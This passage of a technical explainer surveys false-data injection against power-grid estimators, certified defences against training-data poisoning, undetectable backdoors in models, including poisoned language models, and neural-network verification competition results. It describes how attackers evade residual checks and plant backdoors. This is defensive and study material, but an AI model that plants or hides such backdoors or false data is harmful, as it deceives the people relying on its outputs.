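Engineers can also check whether data satisfy relations that must hold for true data. For example, a power line may split into two branches, with one meter on the main line and one on each branch. If losses are negligible, the main reading must equal the sum of the branch readings, such as 100 = 60 + 40 kilowatts. If an attacker changes only the first branch reading to 80, the check fails because the branch readings now add up to 120. But if the attacker also changes the main reading to 120, the check passes.

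Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the checks used in grid control have the same weakness. A control centre estimates unknown quantities x, here the two branch flows, from meter readings z. In the simplified linear model, z = Hx + e, where e is measurement error and each row of the matrix H describes how one reading depends on x. The software finds the best estimate x̂ and computes the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, which measures the mismatch between the actual readings and those predicted from x̂. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold.

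An attacker can choose any error c and add Hc to the readings. Because the estimate is a linear function of the readings, it moves by exactly c, and the new residual is

‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The attack leaves the mismatch unchanged. In the example, c = (20, 0) adds 20 to the first branch, and Hc = (20, 20, 0) adds 20 to the main meter and the first branch meter.

In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that controlling ten meters was usually enough to shift one estimated quantity by a chosen amount. They also note obstacles to such an attack: many meters are in protected places, the grid's configuration changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and experienced operators may notice something odd.

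*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to the full nonlinear equations of alternating current. Physically possible readings form a curved surface in the space of all readings, and the residual measures the distance to that surface. A residual-based detector therefore accepts false readings on or very near the surface, however the attacker found them. Xiao and Weng built such readings from historical measurements and the general form of the power equations, without a model of the particular grid. Detectors that learn the surface from data also miss false readings of this kind.

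Secure meters can expose false readings, but only if there are enough of them. If only the main meter is secure, an attacker can still shift 20 kilowatts from one branch's reading to the other's, because the false readings of 80 and 20 still add up to the main meter's 100. If one branch meter is also secure, the two secure readings determine what the third should be, so a large false value can be detected. In general, the secure readings must be enough to determine every unknown quantity by themselves.

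Training records pose the same difficulty. An engineer can check that vibration rises before a bearing's recorded failure, but if someone shifts both the rise and the failure later by 300 hours, the record still passes the check.

### Certifying predictions by partition and vote

It may be possible to prove that a few false records do not change a prediction, even if nobody can prove that every record is true. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by dividing the training data into k shards, using a hash of each record to choose its shard. A separate model learns from each shard, and the prediction for a new input is the class that gets the most votes from the models.

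Inserting or deleting one record changes only one shard, and therefore only one model, because the record's content alone determines its shard. If records were assigned in order instead, one deletion would move all the later records and could change nearly every shard. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged shard always produces the same model.

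In the worst case, one bad record gives an attacker full control of one vote. The attacker does the most damage by moving that vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the gap is g and ties go to the winner, the certified radius is therefore g/2, rounded down.

Suppose 250 models classify a bearing, with 170 voting "worn", 60 voting "sound" and 20 voting "unclear". The gap between "worn" and "sound" is 110 votes, and the radius is 55. After 55 worst-case changes, the two classes have 115 votes each and the tie rule keeps the answer "worn", but one more such change would reverse it. If ties went to "sound", the radius would be 54. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two shards, so a radius of 55 covers only 27 altered records.

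This guarantee holds even if somebody inserted up to 55 records into the airline's data. The vote gives the same answer as it would have without them, though that answer may still be wrong. The airline also needs separate evidence that there are no more than 55 such records, which signatures can help provide. If one laboratory signed and supplied only 40 records, all 40 could be fabricated without changing this prediction, but if it supplied 5,000, the certificate would not protect against a fault that affected all its tests. The airline could put each laboratory's data in its own shard, so that the radius is measured in laboratories instead of records. With five laboratories, however, there would be only five models and a radius of at most two.

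The vote gap can never exceed the number of models, so k models can certify at most k/2 changes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents compromised language models of every size tested. Certifying protection against 250 inserted records takes at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all vote the same way, and protection against 250 altered records takes at least 1,000.

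Using more models also leaves less data for each one. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The median radius in the table is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images had a correct and certified answer.

| Training images | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
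| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 images, and thousands of weak models still produce a good vote. On the other datasets, adding shards lowered the accuracy and the radius.

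The results are much better if only the labels can be false. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use its own shard only for the labels. With 1,000 shards, the vote on animals and vehicles was right 89.0% of the time, and the median radius was 392 changed labels. This might apply to an airline that trusted its sensor recordings but not the failure times people entered by hand.

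### The lethal dose conjecture

The table suggests that tasks are harder to protect when a model needs more data to learn them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a general rule in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the number of clean records that the most data-efficient learning method needs to reliably predict the answer for a given input. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n bad records for that input.

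A rare type of bearing shows why this is plausible. Suppose it accounts for one record in 1,000, and data on other types don't show whether a certain vibration pattern means wear in this one. A learning method then needs about n = 1,000 records to get even one relevant example. A training set of N = 100,000 records contains about 100 relevant ones. If an attacker reverses the labels on those 100, the result is exactly the data that would have arisen if the pattern meant the opposite. No learning method can tell the two situations apart, so about N/n = 100 changes are enough to defeat any defence.

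Wang and colleagues generalize the argument using the total variation distance δ between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A method needs on the order of 1/δ records to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make N records from one distribution look like N records from the other by changing δN of them on average. So as δ shrinks, a method needs more records to distinguish the distributions, and an attacker needs to change a smaller fraction of them.

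The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows how clean data arise and can both insert and remove records. It excludes methods that ignore their data, such as a program that always answers "worn", which is immune to poisoning but has not learned anything. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in a few idealised settings, including one where each class corresponds to a single input and another where the labels of different inputs are unrelated, so a model can only memorise them. They also proved it for classes that form round Gaussian clusters of equal width. It remains unproven for real images or sensor data.

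If it is true, partition and vote is already close to the best possible defence. A developer can divide N records into N/n shards of n records each, giving each model just enough data to be right more often than not. The gap in the vote and the certified radius are then both fixed fractions of N/n. Further progress would have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer records. Wang and colleagues tried this by training each model on artificially varied copies of its images. At similar accuracy, the number of bad records the vote could tolerate roughly doubled for images of animals and vehicles and more than tripled for traffic signs.

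The conjecture concerns an attack on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because the records that spoil one prediction may have no effect on another. Making the airline misjudge one rare bearing is therefore easier than ruining the whole estimator.

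### Certificates for generated text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so a single changed token can alter everything that follows. There are also far too many possible answers to treat each as a class. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended partition and vote to text generation in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They certify two properties. An answer is stable if a given number of changes to the training data cannot alter any of its tokens, and valid if those changes cannot make the model produce a specified harmful text.

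Validity can be much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose that 100 models vote on the next token, with 60 votes for "Add", 40 for "Mix" and none for a harmful alternative. Changing eleven votes can make "Mix" win, so stability holds for at most ten changes. To make the harmful token win, an attacker has to take votes from both leaders. After 33 changed votes, the harmful token has at most 33 votes and the other two share at least 67, so one of them still has at least 34. The harmful token therefore needs at least 34 changed votes to win. For a longer text, the simplest certificate uses the smallest radius (the number of changes tolerated) at any position.

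In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to call software tools, each on 100 of the 50,000 examples. Any call to a different valid tool counted as harmful. The median validity radius was 249, or 0.5% of the examples, just below the maximum of 250. As before, though, altering an example counts as two changes. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, a delay that enough parallel hardware could remove. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

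The guarantees were weaker for models that learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers. Here Ghitu and Wicker used 20 shards and models with one to four billion parameters. With ordinary voting, the first token was guaranteed not to change in 86% to 95% of answers if one record was changed, but in only 10% to 46% if nine were. The certified protection against a harmful text covered an average of 20 to 25 tokens for one changed record, and eight or nine tokens for nine changed records. Some later passages had larger radii, which Ghitu and Wicker attribute to models falling back on the same stock phrases and refusals. A large radius may therefore mean only that the models agree on an unhelpful answer.

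These certificates are conservative by design. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered. The attack that worked best on a single model succeeded 49% of the time against that model, but only 6% of the time against the vote.

The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model. If poisoned data had put a backdoor in that model during pretraining, every copy could inherit it, and they might vote unanimously for the attacker's answer. Covering the pretraining data too would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text. Each certificate also applies to only one prompt, so if an attacker can change the prompt, the copies vote again and the new result has its own radius.

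### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

An airline that buys a finished model has to trust the training process as well as the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier can sometimes deliver a classifier with a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the answer they want by slightly changing any input. Without the key, no test that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing whether the classifier has the backdoor.

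The scope of the result depends on what the customer can examine. If the customer can only run the model, a supplier can add such a backdoor to any classifier. If the customer also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain ways of training simple models, including some networks with a single hidden layer. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice. Even in the second case, every training record could be true and every signature valid, and the model could still have a backdoor.

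The result also limits verifiers. Suppose one training method always produces robust networks, while a dishonest supplier produces networks that look the same but have a counterexample near every input. A sound verifier never reports the supplier's networks as robust. If it could quickly prove that the robust networks are robust, it would distinguish the two kinds, which undetectability rules out. Any fast and sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all the networks from the robust training method too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. But if a verifier does prove robustness within some radius of an input, no backdoor can change the answer within that radius.

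Attackers who control only the labels of training examples have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers. If training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it and the attack fails.

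Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in a single secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Both accuracies stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, when the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights.

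The defender in this argument needs correctly labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger, which access to the model's weights does not automatically provide. The result also does not cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around the secret rule, or one who controls the training process, as the supplier does in the 2022 result.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way of removing backdoors without detecting them, which it compares to washing germs off your hands whether or not you can see them. It starts from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and asks the program for x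 + u, then for y − u, and finally for the sum of those two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most frequent answer makes an error very unlikely.

With a backdoor, unlike with random errors, the attacker chooses where the model fails. But the model must still be accurate on typical inputs, or the customer would reject it. Random queries will therefore mostly avoid the corrupted inputs, even if the input of interest is corrupted. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it only queries points near the original input. An attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with little effect on average accuracy, and the smoothed classifier will then return the attacker's answer with a large certified radius.

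The method uses a known relation between the right answer for one input and the right answers for other, random inputs, as in the addition example, where u cancels. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method does not require the model's weights or any assumption about how the supplier built the model. The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but an individual answer can still be wrong.

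Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that some assumption about the task is unavoidable. An engineer might justify such an assumption for a bearing whose wear follows a simple formula, but could then perhaps fit that formula to trusted data and not need the supplier's model. They therefore count the method as useful only if it takes less work than learning the task from scratch. Recognising objects in photographs has no comparably simple formula. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real models.

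## Tests of verification tools

Tests on real tools help users judge whether a verifier will handle a particular network, which worst-case theorems can't show. Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. For each instance, a tool can prove the property, supply a counterexample or stop without an answer.

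### Results of the competition

Thirteen tools competed in July 2026 on 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones, which fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. αβ-CROWN won, as it had the year before. According to Ladner and colleagues, it decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One other answer was marked wrong. It left 208 instances undecided, 190 of them from five benchmarks of image classifiers.

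The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 instances and had no answer marked wrong. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines several known ways of computing bounds with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Although AI wrote most of it, Vibecheck came close to a program that researchers had developed over years. However, users have to judge its soundness mainly from tests like these.

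In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues evaluated seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. αβ-CROWN decided 2,575 regular instances, proving the property in 1,493 and finding counterexamples in 1,082. The difference between the two years' results does not measure progress, because the regular track gained eight benchmarks.

The competition winner's 94% success rate in 2026 does not predict how often a verifier will succeed on a new network. Participants vote on the benchmarks and can adjust their tools to them in advance. The αβ-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks and removed instances that a simple method could already prove from some of them, which lowers the success rate. Several organisers also develop competing tools, although they publish the result files and scoring programs.

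The SuperSimple entry gives a better idea of what a non-expert can expect. It searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without branching, and it ran on a machine with no graphics processor. It still decided 1,551 regular instances, or 46%. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it decided 149 of 150, one fewer than the winner. An engineer with an unfamiliar network and no help from a tool's developers can probably expect a result between SuperSimple's and αβ-CROWN's.

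### Network size and the question asked

Reports of progress in verification often give the number of parameters (weights and added constants) in the largest network. This number means little unless the report also states which property the tool proved. The table shows αβ-CROWN's 2026 results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
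|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Stability across regions of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Correct advice across regions of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same class when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same class when the camera moves by, for example, 0.00001 metres | 93 | 6 | 1 |
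| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Same class when every pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class after changes to anything from one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark is based on the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues analysed in 2017. It checks four properties on all 45 of the system's networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 instances. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and αβ-CROWN often needed only about two seconds. In 47 of the instances, the network violates the property.

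VGG16, an image classifier, has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the drone controller. Yet four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 instances, while only αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about the drone controller. When only one of 50,176 pixels changes, most ReLU units in VGG16 stay on the same side of zero, so a verifier has few cases to check separately. The drone property covers regions of positions and speeds, where even a small network can behave in many ways.

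The vision transformers are much smaller than those in commercial use. Transformers use attention, which compares parts of the input with each other and is harder to bound than a weighted sum. The benchmark therefore uses networks with two or three layers and replaces one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. αβ-CROWN still failed to settle 77 of the 200 instances, although each instance allows pixel values to change by only one brightness step.

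MetaRoom comes closer to a physical threat model because it describes how an indoor robot's camera might move. But the movement it covers is only 0.00001 metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a moving robot travels between two pictures. The benchmark also simplifies the movement by finding the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves, then allowing every combination of values in those ranges. Most of these combinations are pictures that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may not correspond to any real movement.

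The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1 to save energy and memory. Two of the three classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 instances. αβ-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, including some that the other tools missed. Networks with high accuracy can therefore still lack robustness around most of the images tested.

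Some benchmarks, unlike those for local robustness, cover every input that can occur. One of these, cersyve, tests whether a safety certificate for a control system holds throughout a bounded space of states. The certificate is a second network that marks which states are safe, and the property requires that the system never leave them. The systems have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 instances, half of them with proofs. Guarantees this broad are feasible for networks with very few inputs, but a network that takes images has thousands.

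Other benchmarks allow more than small changes to each pixel. In one, a generator network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier analyses the generator and the classifier together as one large network. Six tools settled all 72 instances, 64 of them with proofs. A generator can specify changes that no simple distance captures, such as a slight rotation of a photograph. But the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include every sheared digit a camera might record.

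### The bearing estimator

Collins Aerospace contributed three versions of its estimator of remaining bearing life, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Each takes 400 to 800 inputs, which are measurements from several sensors at successive times. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

- **Robustness.** Between two and 16 of the inputs around a test point change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay within a stated range.
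- **Monotonicity.** Inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a test point in one direction, and the estimate must move the right way. For example, it must not rise as the signs of wear get worse.
- **If-then rules.** When the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in the range that engineers expect.

Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026. They proved that the network had the stated property in 45 instances and found counterexamples in the other 17, more than a quarter of the total. A counterexample is still useful to an engineer because it gives concrete sensor readings to examine or add to the training data.

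The results are encouraging for an airline because current tools can answer these questions completely for a realistic piece of equipment. However, the questions are narrow, since at most 16 inputs, or no more than 4%, change at once. A drifting sensor affects its measurement at every time step, which may alter more inputs than the benchmark allows.

Verification tools can also find failures in larger aerospace networks. A second Collins benchmark has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, and four tools found counterexamples for all six of its instances. Because every instance has a counterexample, the benchmark does not test how well the tools can prove properties of such a network.

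### How the organisers judge an answer

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for giving no answer and −150 for a wrong answer. The penalty discourages guessing, but a guess still raises the expected score if it is more than 93.75% likely to be correct.

The organisers can check a counterexample directly but have no comparable check for a claim that a property is true, so they accept the claim unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. An unsound tool can therefore do well on properties that are true. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for violations near the most extreme outputs. If it finds none, it may answer "true" without a proof, and its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers credited it with 204 of them in 2026.

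The vision transformer benchmark shows how uncertain a score can be. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while αβ-CROWN managed 123. ACT may have found a better method, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an extensive search found a counterexample, so other tools had little chance of refuting a false proof. The designers warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT received full marks on this benchmark, but ten of its answers on other benchmarks were marked wrong.

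The number of wrong answers is also hard to interpret, because it combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof would worry an operator much more, since it could put an unsafe network into service, while an invalid counterexample only wastes an engineer's time. The organisers recorded 1,135 wrong answers across all 13 tools on the regular benchmarks, 955 of them from a new tool called Agate. Its developer attributes its poor results partly to a late bug that corrupted counterexamples after the search had found them.

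### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid these problems by building networks for which they already know the right answer. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Its designer generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four tools got all 100 right. The theorem still holds, but the best tools can evidently handle random formulas of this size. Another tool, SuperSimple, had 14 answers marked wrong on this benchmark and none on the others in the competition.

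ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. If a unit's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the unit is decided and simply outputs z. An engineer could write the same value as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which now contains two undecided units. The correct answer for the original network must also be correct for the altered one. αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances of this benchmark, which mixes original and altered networks, while the fifth-best tool settled 94. The altered instances had three times as long a time limit, so the results do not show that the changes made no difference to the best tools.

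SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers claim false proofs. Some of its networks contain counterexamples deliberately hidden so that standard search methods will probably miss them. A tool that treats a failed search as evidence of robustness will give a wrong answer on these networks. Among the 60 instances, αβ-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT only seven. PyRAT left the rest undecided instead of claiming a proof, as a sound verifier should. NeuralSAT, another leading tool, had eight answers marked wrong on this benchmark. αβ-CROWN had one, its only answer marked wrong on any benchmark.

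Troxell and colleagues built a more general set of tests, which includes the pairs of units with ordered constants. Each network comes with a mathematical argument that it is robust, and its designers can make it gradually harder to verify without losing that argument. Some of the networks are hard because of their size. Suppose vibration lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the first layer computes

ReLU(0.1 − vibration) + ReLU(vibration − 0.5).

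This is zero for every vibration in the range. The rest of the network therefore receives a constant, so the answer cannot change, even if there are millions of units in later layers.

Other networks have many units close to the point where they switch, which makes relaxations loose. Their true worst case is still easy to find, because the scores of the wrong classes are convex functions, which reach their maximum over a box at a corner. If ten inputs matter, evaluating all 2^10 = 1,024 corners gives the exact worst case. A verifier that fails on such a network therefore fails because of its method.

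A third kind of test examines how a verifier behaves near the boundary. Troxell and colleagues compute the exact radius at which a small network's answer first changes, then test the verifier at a radius just below it. The toy bearing monitor changes its answer at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.29999, the vibration is always at least 0.00001, and the "worn" score is higher by at least 0.00002. The property is true, but a verifier that rounds too coarsely or accepts small violations may report a counterexample.

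Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on their tests and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one previously unreported implementation bug. Different verifiers struggled with different kinds of network, so a user might reasonably run more than one. The artificial networks don't resemble trained ones, so a success rate on them would not carry over to an aircraft component. But an error on any of them is a real error in the same tool that would analyse the component.

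### Rounding and the program that runs

In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so the evaluation machine might fail to reproduce a genuine violation that a tool had found on another machine. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. When they required an exact violation on the evaluation machine, the seven tools gave a total of 62 wrong answers. When they allowed an error of one millionth, the total rose to 495. All 433 additional wrong answers were claims of robustness that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted.

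SobolBox, which does not compute sound bounds, gave 382 of these 433 answers. NNV gave 19 and CORA gave 18, and both of these tools do compute such bounds. αβ-CROWN had no errors under either rule. NNV had none under the stricter rule, so whether a tool has given a false proof can depend on a tolerance of one millionth.

The 2026 rules treat borderline cases differently. A counterexample must lie exactly within the perturbation set, but its output may miss the required violation by up to 0.0001. A tool that submits such a near miss receives full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. For the monitor at ε = 0.29999, one tool could earn ten points for proving the property, and another could earn ten points for submitting as a counterexample a reading at which "worn" still scores highest, by only 0.00002.

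An extended benchmark on adaptive cruise control has 50 instances. αβ-CROWN proved 34 of them, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each found counterexamples for 17. These add up to 51, so at least one instance received both answers, and the organisers penalised neither. The tolerance rule appears to explain this. The rule is a sensible way to score a competition, but a manufacturer has to decide which of the two answers applies to its car.

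Such disagreements arise because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1004 to 1000, so it calculates 1000 + 4 − 1000 as 0 but 1000 − 1000 + 4 as 4.

Interval arithmetic does not remove the problem, even when the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact result. If the verifier adds the three numbers in the second order, it needs no rounding and obtains the interval [4, 4]. This interval contains the exact sum, so the verifier is sound for the ideal network. But a program that adds the numbers in the first order outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

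Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness in general. They also argue that bounding the running program's output is much harder computationally. Rounding will rarely matter for an ordinary network with a wide margin between its scores. It matters most when a verifier works close to the boundary, as when engineers want the largest radius they can prove.

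Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is to widen the bounds by the largest error that rounding could cause in any order of addition. In the example, rounding can change the result of each addition by up to 0.5%, and the sizes of the three numbers add up to 2,004. Two additions can therefore cause an error of about 20, so the widened interval runs from −16 to 24 and contains both 0 and 4. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is far more precise, but adding 1,000 numbers of size 1 still requires a margin of about 0.06, and these margins can accumulate through many layers. PyRAT's developers say that their tool accounts for floating-point rounding. In 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors, although the tool can also use graphics processors.

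Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of additions. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.01, so additions are exact unless the result is too large to store. Multiplication still requires rounding. For example, 0.33 × 0.33 is 0.1089, which becomes 0.11. An engineer who uses fixed-point arithmetic must therefore verify the network with its rounded weights and products, and cannot rely on a proof about the original network.

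Fixed-point arithmetic also appears in systems based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a supplier prove something about a network without revealing its weights. Baluta (2026), in *Azkaban*, points out that earlier systems of this kind overlooked rounding errors, which are larger in the arithmetic these proofs use. Azkaban computes intervals that allow for these errors, and Baluta describes it as the first system to certify robustness in this way. An airline could use such a system to check a supplier's claim about a secret network, but would still need evidence that the aircraft runs the same network.

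Another remedy is to have a computer check definitions and proofs. The TorchLean project defines neural networks in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, so engineers can state precisely which arithmetic a guarantee refers to. The code that runs on a particular processor must still match that definition. The organisers of VNN-COMP also hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that an independent program can check. This would reduce the need to trust a large, complicated verifier, since the checking program can be much simpler.

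Apart from rounding differences, the verified network can differ from the one in use because benchmark designers often change networks so that tools can analyse them. For instance, one system for finding records in a database chooses among many small networks in several stages, but the competition's benchmark replaces them with a single larger network because most tools can't handle the choice. In another benchmark, a much smaller network replaces the main part of an object detector. Proofs about the changed networks are useful for comparing verifiers, but they do not apply to the original systems.

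### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured it for the 2026 competition on six networks trained with a recent method designed to make proofs easier. The test images came from CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has slightly larger pictures in 200 classes. The verifier, αβ-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

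| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

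Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wants proofs that cover changes of two brightness steps therefore loses some of that accuracy, and still gets no proof for about a third of the images. At eight steps, a change people barely notice in most pictures, the network classifies 57% of unaltered images correctly, and there is a proof for 35%.

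The wide network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may be more robust. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wide network would have a robust accuracy of 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A developer who selects networks by certified accuracy may therefore reject the more robust one because it is harder to verify.

These proofs also take a lot of computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. Those attempts alone took about 830 hours, or nearly 35 days on one machine. Developers can accept such delays before they release a network, but complete verifiers are too slow to check each new picture in a camera system that has to react within a fraction of a second. Even an instant proof would not show that the network is right about a new picture,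 because pictures in operation come without correct labels.

### Language models

None of the regular benchmarks contains a model that generates text. The closest is safeNLP, which covers two small classifiers that could screen questions before they reach a chatbot. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and a company could use it to make sure that its chatbot tells users that it is a machine. The other detects requests for medical advice.

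A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units then assigns a class. The designers collected variants of a sentence with the same meaning, some made by changing letters or words and others by having another language model rephrase the whole sentence. They defined the perturbation set as the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The verifier had to show that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

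αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The classifiers failed on 61% of the boxes, although their training had included a search for errors inside such boxes. But most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample does not show that a user could write a question that causes the error. A proof is also limited, because somebody may phrase the question in a way that the designers did not think of, and its embedding may fall outside the box.

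Each classifier has about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the much larger language model that produces the embeddings, so nobody has verified how that model responds to a new spelling or phrase. The vision transformers in the competition use the same basic architecture as language models, but the larger one has only 76,000 parameters. A language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 13,000 times as large.

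Attention also multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so bounding each number separately can again give too wide a range. If two numbers are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product cannot be negative, but separate bounds would allow it to be as low as −1. Troxell and colleagues' tests include single attention modules and conditions under which the same part of the input always receives the most attention. Developers can use these tests to find errors in how their tools handle attention before they try to verify whole language models.

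Language models are hard to verify both because of their size and because the property to be proved is hard to specify. For an image, engineers can limit how far each pixel changes, but no formula describes all the sentences that have the same meaning or all the acceptable answers to a question. A verifier that could analyse a full language model would still need such a specification to prove that the model's answers are safe.

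## Experiments with corrupted training data

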